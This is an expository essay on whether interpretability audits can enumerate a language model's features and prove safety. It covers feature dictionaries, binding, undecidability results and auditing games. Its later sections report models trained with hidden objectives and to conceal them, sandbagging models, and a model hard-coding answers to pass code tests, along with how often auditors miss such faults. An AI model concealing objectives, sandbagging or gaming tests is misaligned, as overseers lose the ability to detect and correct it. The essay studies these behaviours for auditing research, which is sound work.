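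They then compared how the remaining features were arranged in the two models, using two measures. The first is how well the arrangements line up after each is rotated and stretched. For middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the score was 0.70, against 0.009 for random matches. The second compares the distances between features, much as Laakso and Cottrell did. Its score was only 0.195, although random matches scored almost zero. The two models therefore arrange these features in related ways, but the distances between features agree only loosely.

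The results also varied by subject. In two Pythia models, 24 elements for emotions matched with a score of 0.83. In Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, 21 elements for countries scored 0.39, which was not clearly better than the score for the same elements in shuffled pairs.

We can't conclude that only 20% of features are shared, because the filters also removed elements for other reasons, and some mismatches may come from the SAEs' random seeds. But the scores describe only the matches that passed the filters. An auditor of one model could use these matches as a guide to some features of another model, but could not assume that the rest of the list applies to the second model.

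Both this study and Laakso and Cottrell's used inputs to decide what to compare. Laakso and Cottrell labelled each point with the colour sample that produced it, and Lan and colleagues matched elements that were active on the same words. An atomist could say that these connections to inputs fix the meanings and that the arrangement is an extra fact about them. The results also fit theories such as Block's, which divide meaning into what a representation refers to and the role it plays in thought. Fodor and Lepore asked what would keep the two parts together, since in principle something could play the role of "water" in a person's thinking but refer to the number four.

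### What a label leaves out

A similar mismatch could mislead an auditor. Two models might each have an element that is active only on Arabic text. Later layers might use it to choose Arabic words for the reply in one model and to refuse the request in the other. An auditor who looked only at the text that activates the elements would label both "Arabic".

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) attributes some of the confusion about features to the word itself, which can mean either something in the network, such as a direction, or the property it represents. The paper calls the first the vehicle and the second the content. A sparse autoencoder finds possible vehicles, and an auditor must then work out their content. Philosophers disagree about whether content depends on a vehicle's inputs, its effects, the training examples or its relations to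 other vehicles.

It helps to separate three claims about what a feature means:

- Its meaning depends on how the network uses it.
- Its meaning depends on everything else in the network.
- Nobody can state its meaning without describing other parts of the network.

The easiest of these claims to accept is that meaning depends on use. Williams and colleagues report Levinstein and Herrmann's argument that a state carrying information about whether a sentence is true should not count as a model's belief unless the model uses it accordingly. An auditor therefore has to also test an element's effects, as Dawlah and colleagues did for the directions they found, but each element can still have its own entry in the list.

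There is less evidence that a feature's meaning depends on everything else. When McCoy and colleagues swapped numbers inside GPT-OSS, the model nearly always gave the right answer to the new sum. This would be surprising if a number's meaning changed substantially with every sum. But arithmetic is unusually regular, and combinations like "pet fish" seem more typical of language. The phrase suggests a small animal, which neither word suggests alone.

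A meaning may depend on other things and still be easy to state. Tuesday is the day it is because of its place among the other six, but "the day after Monday" is a perfectly good description of it. By contrast, each neuron in Thorpe's dense code is on for eight of the 16 coloured shapes, and there may be no better description of what it stands for than a list of the eight. Its meaning is hard to state separately, although it depends on only three other neurons. (Smith's essay was about knowledge that has no feature at all, which is a different problem.)

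Even an accurate label may be too general for an auditor to act on. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that conceal information. The first hides a malicious ability from regulators, the second withholds the home addresses of public figures, and the third withholds a diagnosis from someone with chest pain and tells them to seek emergency care. An auditor who labelled all three "conceals information" would have to examine more of the model to find out which one to remove.

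### Labels that fail on new text

Researchers usually label an element by looking at text that activates it. This can show what the activating texts have in common, but not whether the element stays inactive on similar text. To test for this, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 examples of activating text for each element and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. They then measured the element's sensitivity, meaning how often it was active on the new texts.

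They applied the test to an SAE with about a million elements, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most elements did well. But of 1,347 that scored high on a standard interpretability test, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. An auditor who relied on the labels of those 82 elements would have missed at least half of the relevant cases.

Tian and colleagues checked whether the new texts were poor imitations by asking human judges to compare them with the original examples, without telling the judges which texts had failed to activate the element. The judges rated 79% of the failed texts as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the texts that activated the element. So the judges could rarely see a difference that would explain why the element was inactive.

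Some of these failures may be cases of absorption, in which a narrower element responds in place of a broader one. In others, the element may have a stable meaning that is narrower than its label. An element labelled "watermelon", for instance, might respond only to watermelons for sale. Low sensitivity therefore shows that a label can fail in contexts where people expect it to hold, but it doesn't prove that meaning depends on context.

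The test probably underestimates how much elements depend on context. Tian and colleagues left out elements that were too rare in a sample of 2 million tokens. They also shortened each element's examples to a few words on either side of where it was active, and left out any element that was then inactive on more than a tenth of them. An element that depends on something earlier in a document would often fail that check. Together, the two filters removed 79% of the elements in SAEs that had about a million.

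Like absorption, low sensitivity was more of a problem in larger dictionaries. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 elements and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million.

### How much dependence an audit can tolerate

An audit could still work if the meaning of each feature depended on only a few others. The auditor would be like a molecularist, who explains "chase" using "try" and "catch" without needing the rest of the language. If the effect of each element depends on which of k other elements are active, the auditor has 2^k cases to check per element. With 131,072 elements, that is about a million cases if k is 3, 134 million if k is 10, and 137 billion if k is 20. Automated tests could handle a few dependencies per element, but the auditor would first have to find out which elements affect which.

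Many weak dependencies could be harder to deal with than a few strong ones. Suppose an element has an effect of 1 when it is active alone, and each of 39 other active elements raises or lowers this effect by 0.02. If the increases and decreases are random and independent, they mostly cancel, and the total change is typically about 0.02 × √39, or 0.12. On ordinary text, the auditor would see a fairly steady effect. But if all 39 elements lowered the effect, it would fall by 0.78, to 0.22.

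This much variation would be acceptable if the auditor only wanted to know what the element usually does. To make a claim about every input, the auditor would need to show either that the 39 changes can never line up or that the model would still be safe if they did.

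## From a list of features to a claim about all behaviour

The fifth requirement for an enumerative audit is that facts about the listed features entail facts about what the model does. To test this separately from the other four, suppose that classicists are entirely right about a model, so that it thinks in a finite set of symbols that keep their meaning wherever they occur. Suppose also that an auditor has a complete list of those symbols. Elhage and colleagues wanted a complete list because it would support claims about every feature. But a safety claim has to cover every thought the model could have or every plan it could carry out, and thoughts and plans are combinations of features.

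### Ten million propositions from 1,010 items

Suppose the model has symbols for 1,000 people and for ten relations between two people, such as "employs" and "owes money to". At one minute per symbol, an auditor could check all 1,010 in about 17 hours. The same symbols can form 10 million simple propositions (10 × 1,000 × 1,000). Checking those at the same rate would take 19 years without a break.

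Adding a symbol for "believes that", which combines a person with a proposition, gives 10 billion propositions like "Ann believes that Bob owes Carol money". The symbol can also apply to these propositions, as in "Dan believes that Ann believes that Bob owes Carol money", and every round multiplies the number by 1,000. This recursion lets 1,011 symbols express an unlimited number of thoughts. Classicists count such productivity in favour of their view of the mind, but it is an obstacle to auditing. A real model's memory would limit the number of thoughts, but there would still be far more than an auditor had time to check.

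The number of combinations matters more because harmless items can form harmful combinations. Suppose an agent looks after a file and its backup, and it can take the steps "delete the original" and "delete the backup". An auditor tests each step separately on a system that holds both copies. One copy survives each time, so the auditor marks both steps as harmless. A plan that contains both steps destroys the data, although neither item on the list means "destroy the data".

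A network doesn't need a separate neuron for each dangerous combination either. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved that a single layer can compute, for every pair of features, whether both are active, using far fewer neurons than there are pairs. For example, 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs. In their construction, each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features and activates when at least two of them are active. Averaging the outputs of the neurons that take input from both features in a pair then shows, with a small error, whether both are active.

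They also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes the same pairs available, so a network could start training with many combinations ready to use. These results assume that features are either on or off and that few are on at once, and they describe what happens as networks grow rather than any particular model. But they suggest that the next layer may be able to respond to a combination even if an auditor finds no element for it.

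### Which features belong together

Even at a single moment, a list of the active features may not determine what the model is representing, because an unordered set can't distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". An auditor would worry more about a model with "user", "assistant" and "deceives" all active, which might have detected that the user is lying or might be planning to lie to the user.

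Networks therefore need some way to bind features together. One of the schemes that Wattenberg and Viégas survey in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* represents an ordered pair of vectors x and y as

r = Ax + By

where A and B are two different matrices. Let John be (1, 0, 0, 0) and Mary (0, 1, 0, 0). Suppose that A leaves a vector unchanged and B moves its numbers two places to the right. With the lover first, "John loves Mary" is (1, 0, 0, 1) and "Mary loves John" is (0, 1, 1, 0), so the order is no longer lost.

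As with tensor products, an SAE trained on such vectors would probably find a separate direction for each name in each position. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. With m concepts and two positions, the dictionary would have 2m elements, and the auditor would need the matrices to tell which two represented the same concept.

Echoes could also mislead an auditor about what a feature does. Suppose a network has one direction for "this word is toxic" and another for "the previous word was toxic". A probe trained on the last word of each prompt might find the second direction, while the first has more influence on what the model writes next. If an auditor deleted the second direction and saw little change, they might wrongly conclude that the model does not use information about toxicity.

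Other binding schemes could hide features. Tensor products of 1,000 concepts with one another give a million possible directions, many of which would be too rare for an SAE to learn. A network might also bind two words by giving them matching identifiers. Only the match would matter, so the identifiers could differ in every text, and no dictionary element would have a stable meaning for the auditor to write down.

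Wattenberg and Viégas offered these possibilities as conjectures in 2024, and later experiments support some of them. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-32B lists of eight characters, each with a description that suggested one of 15 traits. While the model was reading about one character, they could also decode the previous character's trait from the model's activation vectors. The probe weights for the current character's traits and the previous character's traits correlated at only 0.11, so a dictionary for this model might well contain two elements for "calm", much like echo features. The similarities between traits also differed between the two sets of weights, so no simple rotation turns one set into the other.

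The two sets have different functions. Experimenters gave the model a list that included "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and asked whether anyone was tall. Replacing the activations at Alice's words changed the model's answer. Replacing those at Bob's words had almost no effect, although Alice's height could also be read from them. The model did use the information at Bob's words to work out who came after Alice.

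Bogdan and Lindsey also tested several models on sentences like "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at matching the people to what they prepared or consumed, and much larger open models often failed. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded, so this is not a permanent weakness of language models. Most models were nearly perfect when four separate sentences gave the same facts. The two versions contain the same people, actions and objects, so an auditor who had only a list of those features could not have predicted which version a model would get wrong.

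### How models look up what they have bound

Some researchers have begun to work out the rules that models use for binding. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B with short texts about, for example, a table manufactured in Australia and a brush designed in France. From the activation vector for "France", they could read two numbers, one marking the object as the second object and the other marking the relation as the second relation. Two to five directions were enough to read both numbers, which identify a cell in a grid with one cell for each combination of object and relation.

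Shifting one of the numbers by a step moved the model's preference towards the answer in the next cell. Disturbing these directions also made the model much less accurate, while disturbing random ones had little effect. This is fairly encouraging for an auditor, because the binding information was orderly and took up little space. But a direction for "second object" doesn't identify the object, so an auditor who finds it on the list still has to look in the text to see which object it refers to.

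Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that models combine several methods of looking things up. In one of their examples, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the model has to answer what Tim loves. The experimenters replaced the activation vector at the end of this prompt with one from another prompt, in which Ann came second and loved pie, and the question was about Ann. There were three possible results:

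- If the vector held a position in the list, the model should pick the second item in the original list, jam.
- If it held Ann's name, the model should pick what Ann loves in the original list, ale.
- If it pointed directly to the answer, the model should pick pie.

Gemma-2-2B used all three methods in lists of 20 pairs or triples. It relied on position at the beginning and end of a list, but position alone accounted for only about 20% of its behaviour in the middle. A formula that combined the three methods matched the model's next-word predictions 95% of the time. Earlier studies had found good evidence for position alone, but they used lists of two or three items, so an auditor who applied their rule to longer lists would have been wrong.

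### What readable source code leaves open

Ordinary software shows what an auditor could do with complete knowledge of both the vocabulary and the rules. A programming language's definition fixes the meaning of every instruction and every way of combining instructions, and anyone with the source code can read all of it.

A short program could try every combination of whole numbers x, y and z from 1 up and n from 3 up, and delete a customer's files if it ever finds that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ. A student could explain every line, but proving that the program never deletes the files means proving Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

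No general method can settle all questions of this kind. Rice's theorem, proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953), applies to any property that depends only on what a program computes, and that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it. The theorem covers "never prints the word LEAK" but not "contains the word 'delete'", because the second property depends on how someone wrote the program.

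The usual proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will stop. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever print LEAK. Given any program P and input i, we could write a new program that runs P on i, hides P's output, and then prints LEAK. The new program prints LEAK exactly when P stops on i, so the checker would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

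Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They define an aligned model as one whose outputs always pass some test of acceptability, and conclude that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI program is aligned.

Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but an auditor has only one model to examine. Rice noted that there would still be "special methods for particular functions", and the proof of Fermat's last theorem is in effect a special method for the program above. Rice's theorem also allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", provided that someone is willing to reject the programs it can't clear. But the theorem does mean that making a system's parts readable won't always make the system easy to verify.

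### Networks as finite objects

Rice's theorem also applies only to programs that can run for an unlimited time. A network with bounded input always stops, and Melo and colleagues point out that an auditor could therefore, in principle, run it on every input. If the input is L bits long, there are 2^L cases. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^47 possible inputs of ten tokens. A computer that checked a billion billion of them per second would need more than 10^21 years to check them all.

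Some methods are faster than trying every input, but probably none is fast for all networks. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given region leads to an output in a forbidden region, even when each layer has at most four neurons. A fast general method for this problem would also give fast methods for a large class of other problems, including many for which nobody has found one.

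A network can also run in a loop, with each output becoming the next input. If the limit on the number of steps is small enough to write out in tally marks, the problem is still NP-complete. If the limit is written as a binary number, the problem becomes NEXP-complete, since 30 binary digits can stand for a billion steps. NEXP-complete problems provably take exponential time in the worst case. With no limit on the number of steps, the problem is undecidable, and the reply that a network is a finite object no longer works.

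The undecidable case requires numbers with unlimited precision, because the construction stores a computer's whole memory in the digits of a few numbers. Real hardware stores only a fixed number of digits. But an AI agent that writes notes and files has memory outside its network, so a limit on one pass through the network does not limit everything the agent can do.

Fixed precision doesn't make the problem easy if inputs can have any length. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that deciding whether a transformer accepts any input at all is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that solving it can require exponentially large amounts of memory. The length of the shortest accepted input can be doubly exponential, growing as 2^(2^n), which has 309 digits when n = 10. Nobody could type an input that long, so an auditor could reasonably limit the length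 of the text, but there would still be far too many shorter inputs to check one by one.

These results describe the hardest cases, and a particular model might have a structure that makes a short proof possible. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses several such results to argue against general guarantees, but accepts that they don't make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

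### How a short proof can cover endless cases

The strongest argument for enumerative audits at this point starts from productivity itself. Recursion produces endless combinations from a few rules. If every basic item has some property, and every rule preserves that property, then everything the rules can build has it too. This method of proof is called structural induction.

We can apply it to the agent that looks after files. Suppose that all its plans come from the following list, in which P and Q stand for any plans, however long:

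1. **Copy:** make one more copy of the file.
2. **Trim:** count the copies, and delete one if there are at least two. Otherwise do nothing.
3. **P then Q:** carry out P and afterwards Q.
4. **If C then P else Q:** check some condition C without changing any files, then carry out P or Q depending on the result.

We call a plan safe if, whenever it starts with at least one copy, at least one copy exists at every moment until it ends. We can check the four items in turn.

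1. Copy is safe, because the number of copies only goes up.
2. Trim is safe, because it deletes a copy only when there are at least two, and so leaves at least one.
3. If P and Q are safe, so is "P then Q". At least one copy exists throughout P, so Q also starts with at least one, and at least one exists throughout Q.
4. If P and Q are safe, so is "if C then P else Q", because the check changes nothing and only one of the two plans runs.

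So every plan is safe. If any plan were unsafe, there would be a shortest unsafe plan. It couldn't be "copy" or "trim", and it couldn't consist of shorter plans, because those would all be safe and the rules would make it safe too. About 10^15 plans consist of just 50 basic steps in a row, and the four checks cover all of them and every longer plan.

Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because it concerns properties that some programs have and others lack, and here the agent's language contains no unsafe plans. Melo and colleagues similarly propose building AI from components that have a proven property, joined only by operations that preserve it, which yields an unlimited number of systems with that property. They conclude that developers should build guarantees into an AI's architecture instead of trying to verify an arbitrary model afterwards. That is good advice for someone designing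 a new system, but an auditor usually receives a model that has already been trained.

The proof also depends on the kind of structure that classicists describe. We checked "P then Q" only once because the rule works the same way whatever P and Q are. Lake and Baroni's model could get a phrase right with one colour and wrong with another, so it would have needed a separate check for each colour. Although compositional structure creates the auditor's problem, it is therefore also the best hope of solving it.

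### Rules of combination and a property they preserve

An audit that ended in such a proof would need two things besides the list of features. The first is the complete set of rules by which the model combines them. Suppose we add a rule to the agent's language that lets it carry out P and Q at the same time. If there are two copies of the file, two "trim" steps could each count two copies and then each delete one, leaving none. The basic steps haven't changed, and both are still safe on their own, but the proof no longer works.

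The same problem can arise between systems. Großmann argues that individually aligned systems can still cause harm as a group. For example, two agents that each followed the original four rules could lose the file if they worked on it at the same time.

The rules also have to hold for combinations of every size, which tests on short inputs can't establish in general. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) examines neural controllers that learn to work on an unlimited grid they can use as memory. It proves that no algorithm can take any two such systems and calculate a length L such that, if they agree on all inputs up to length L, they agree on every input. The researchers have to use a controller's particular structure to certify it. The list experiments of Gur-Arieh and colleagues show the same difficulty in practice, since a rule that worked for three items was unreliable for twenty.

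Approximate rules are not enough for a long chain of combinations either. If each step preserved a property 99% of the time, and failures were independent, a 100-step plan would preserve it only 37% of the time. The formula that predicts language models' lookups 95% of the time is a good scientific result, but an induction would need a rule with no exceptions, or a proof that the exceptions can't add up to anything dangerous.

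The auditor also needs a property that still holds when steps are combined. "Leaves a copy when tested on a system with two" was true of both deletion steps at the start of this section, but it is not true of one followed by the other, because the second step starts with only one copy. "Safe" works because it applies to any starting point with at least one copy, and because "trim" checks how many copies there are.

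A final check can sometimes guarantee the property regardless of what happens earlier. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that tests each output and replaces any that fails with a harmless default. If the test is correct and always finishes, every output that leaves the system passes it, whether or not anyone has listed the model's features. Such a test is easy to write for whether a number is between 0 and 1, but much harder to write for whether an answer is deceptive.

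Olah gave "the model will never lie" as an example of a claim worth proving. Suppose an auditor could show that a model never writes a sentence that contradicts what it represents as true. This would hold for texts of any length, because they are made up of such sentences. But the model could still tell a customer that a car's brakes passed an inspection in March and leave out that they failed one in June. Showing that no single sentence is misleading would not show that the whole text isn't, because that also depends on what the model leaves out and what the reader will conclude.

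## Searching a model for a particular hidden fault

Many auditors want to know whether a model has one particular kind of fault, such as a hidden objective, which is a narrower question than whether it will ever lie. If the fault exists, they only have to find it once, so an incomplete dictionary may be enough. An auditor who finds a suspicious element can test it by intervening on the model or searching the training data, and the result doesn't depend on what the dictionary has missed.

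It is harder to show that a fault is absent. A search that finds nothing is some evidence of absence, but the strength of that evidence depends on the detection rate, the share of such faults the search would find. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a certain fault, so the probability for any one model is 10%. A search finds 80% of these faults and never raises a false alarm. It flags 80 models and clears 920, of which 20 have the fault. A clean result lowers the probability from 10% to 20/920, or about 2.2%. If the search found only 30% of the faults, a clean result would lower it to 70/970, or about 7.2%.

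False alarms are a smaller problem than missed faults because the auditor can follow up on a flagged model but has nothing in particular to examine after a clean result. If the search also flagged 10% of the healthy models, the auditor could examine all 170 flagged models more closely, even though 90 of them would be healthy.

To measure a detection rate, researchers need models they know to be faulty. The only naturally occurring faults they know about are those someone has already found, which are probably easier to find than the rest. A search that found 80% of the known faults might therefore find a much smaller share of the unknown ones. Researchers usually solve this problem by planting faults themselves.

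### A planted objective

In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model, and other people try to find it without knowing what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the fault as a hidden objective to do whatever reward models would score highly, even when the reward models were wrong. Reward models are models that score answers during training. The team planted the objective in two stages. The first stage added invented documents to the model's training text. These documents discussed a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 preferences all reward models supposedly share, from liking chocolate in recipes to disliking advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model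 to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective. SAEs were among the tools that helped, but later work at Anthropic, which used AI agents instead of human teams, made their contribution look less impressive. According to Fraser-Taliente's team, the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The SAE may have been little more than an elaborate way to search for incriminating text. That would be less useful for a natural fault, which may not come from any particular documents.

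Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the game again with an SAE trained only on generic text. It had elements for some symptoms of the fault, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the cause, the idea of a reward model's bias. It did not reliably help the agents.

The agents' assumptions also affected what they found. Those that could search only the model's pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, did better than those that could search all its training data. Agents with access to all the data mostly searched the later stages of training, where they expected the fault to come from.

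### How much detection rates vary

Testing for a single planted objective can't provide a general detection rate. Sheshadri's team therefore built AuditBench, a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, two models learned it from example conversations and two from documents that described it. Within each pair, one model had stronger training against confessing.

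An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right. When it could only chat with the model, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which used a second model to write many varied passages for the target model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0% without access to the target's activations. SAEs made little difference overall.

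One exception was a model that argued against AI regulation. The agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE, though the best tool succeeded in 15 of 16. Another model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected answers. The SAE showed elements for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the fault. A list can therefore include a relevant element without leading the auditor to the right hypothesis.

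Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. If we treat these figures as detection rates, finding no fault would lower a 10% probability that the model has one to 5.1% for the easiest type and 8.0% for the hardest. Even these reductions are generous, because the agent always made ten guesses. The benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would report a fault in a model that has none.

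In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors would falsely accuse models of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, and the other three had harmless oddities that might look suspicious. After up to 160 hours of work, a second team classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three models that weren't sandbagging. When the second team was also allowed to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

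Training on a single correct example from the test was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer could therefore remove this kind of fault without being able to tell which models had it. Taylor and colleagues say that one team of auditors and ten models, including the five in a practice game, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

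The way researchers plant a fault also affects how easy it is to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small language models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then searched for the quirks with several tools, including the Jacobian lens and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activation vectors.

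The same tool often did much better on one version of a quirk than on another. Quirks tended to be harder to find when the experimenters had mixed them into the model's original training, which is more realistic than adding them afterwards. They were generally much harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. These models had only about a billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones. Still, an auditor who measured a detection rate of 80% on one type of planted fault could not assume the same rate for a natural fault.

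### Descriptions in place of a dictionary

An SAE can only describe an activation vector with the elements in its dictionary. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describes it in ordinary sentences instead. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. Training repeats these steps:

1. Run the original model on some text and record an activation vector x from one layer.
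2. Give x to the first copy, the verbalizer, in the place where its prompt would normally contain a word. The verbalizer writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give only the description to the second copy, the reconstructor, which produces a vector x̂.
4. Adjust both copies to reduce the squared distance between x and x̂. The reconstructor learns directly from the error, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

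Nothing in these steps requires the description to be readable or true, so the two copies could develop a private code. To discourage this, the developers first train both copies on another Claude model's summaries of the text before each activation. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to the style it learned from the summaries. For three Claude models, explained variance was about 0.3 to 0.4 after this preparation and 0.6 to 0.8 after the full training. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered explained variance only slightly, so the copies were probably not relying much on a private code.

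We can also test a description by editing it. Fraser-Taliente's team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet. The line ended in "grab it", and the description of the activation at its end mentioned a rabbit, although the model had not yet written the second line. The team changed the rabbit to a mouse and made matching changes to the other rhymes. They reconstructed a vector from each version of the description and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

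A sentence can record who did what to whom, which an unordered list of features can't. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested whether descriptions of a model's activations captured such details, for example whether Alice lent Bob a book or Bob lent one to Alice. A judge model answered questions about a text using a description of the activation it produced, and then using the description for a very similar text with a different answer. The right description made the correct answer roughly two to three times as likely as the wrong description did early in training, and about three to eleven times as likely later. The questions also covered topic, tense and other properties, so the result doesn't show how well the descriptions record who did what to whom.

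Ordinary language is productive in the way that classicists said thought is, so a verbalizer can describe a state that has no entry in any feature dictionary. This doesn't show that the activation vector has the structure of a sentence, because the verbalizer is a language model and would write sentences about almost any vector. An auditor can't check every possible description in advance the way they might check every element of a dictionary. An NLA therefore helps an auditor search a model but doesn't provide a list of the model's features.

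Fraser-Taliente's team tested NLAs on the model with the hidden objective. An AI agent succeeded if it established that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited documented biases of reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Some descriptions named the fictional Oxford study, although the text used to train the NLA did not mention it. The verbalizer had started as a copy of the faulty model, so it could use what that model had learned.

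This is a clear improvement but still a low detection rate. If each investigation had a 15% chance of success and the results were independent, ten investigations would succeed at least once about 80% of the time. The auditor would then have to recognise the right report among eight or nine wrong ones. Repeating the investigation would not help if the NLA could not describe the fault at all. The choice of layer also mattered, as NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the model's habits but not the reward models behind them.

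### What a good reconstruction leaves unchecked

The descriptions contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente's team found that claims about general themes were more often true than specific claims, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training.

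Lek and colleagues examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions had no support in the original text or contradicted it. The true error rate may be lower, because a correct claim about what the model is planning would also count as unsupported. A judge given only the descriptions could still answer simple questions about the text correctly 79% to 86% of the time. When the team trained its own NLAs, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

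Training can correct some of these errors. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a short final training stage in which another model rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones, and the descriptions became substantially more accurate. But this works only for claims that someone can check against the text, and an auditor mostly needs to know about the audited model's reasoning.

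Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests the wrong thing, because a description can identify a model's internal state without explaining what that state does. For example, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas. If a model is working out the capital of the state that contains Dallas, only the first phrase shows how Texas entered its reasoning. A reconstructor that needed only to identify Texas would score both phrases equally. It could also give a high score to a description that identified an internal state but added a false account of its purpose.

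The experiment with the rabbit and the mouse partly answers this objection, because it tested the description's effect on what the model wrote. Šekrst and Geld accept that such interventions are informative, but they worry that the advice to confirm descriptions by other methods is hardest to follow where auditors most need it. Researchers can confirm that a model planned a rhyme, but they have no independent record of whether a model believes it is being tested, or of a hidden objective that nobody planted.

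In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the tools on natural behaviour whose causes they could check. One model misread a programming function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after the experimenters renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the original names had evidently misled it. The experimenters collected many such cases and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. NLAs, SAEs and activation oracles all failed to improve the agent's predictions.

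This may be because planted faults are unusually visible. A planted secret can appear in the activations as a concept unrelated to the prompt, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary part of the prompt, such as the word "max". The tools usually showed both the cause and the behaviour, but the NLA explicitly connected them in only 0.6% of the cases where the change mattered. The agents could not intervene on the model, and editing the prompt could reveal the cause of every behaviour. The result therefore doesn't rule out success with hidden objectives, but it is a reason not to apply detection rates for planted faults to natural ones.

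Better reconstruction doesn't necessarily make an NLA better at finding faults either. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reviews a study in which further training improved reconstruction, but the descriptions' success at revealing planted behaviours fell or fluctuated. Bazzani and Mossing saw a similar decline on two of their tests, about the historical period of a text and methods for solving mathematical problems. They suggest that the verbalizer may replace information an auditor wants with information more useful for rebuilding the vector.

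### Use in audits before release

Anthropic has nevertheless used these tools to investigate models before releasing them. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred, from very little evidence, that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the auditors to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which the question had been translated into English but the answer had not. The descriptions did not have to be complete or even very reliable, because the auditors confirmed the hypothesis in the training data.

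The auditors may not have needed an NLA to think of the correct cause. Karvonen and colleagues described the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for possible causes. One model included the correct cause in its first three suggestions in all 10 attempts, and the other did so in 6 of 10. When an auditor has already noticed a puzzling behaviour, choosing between explanations may be harder than thinking of them.

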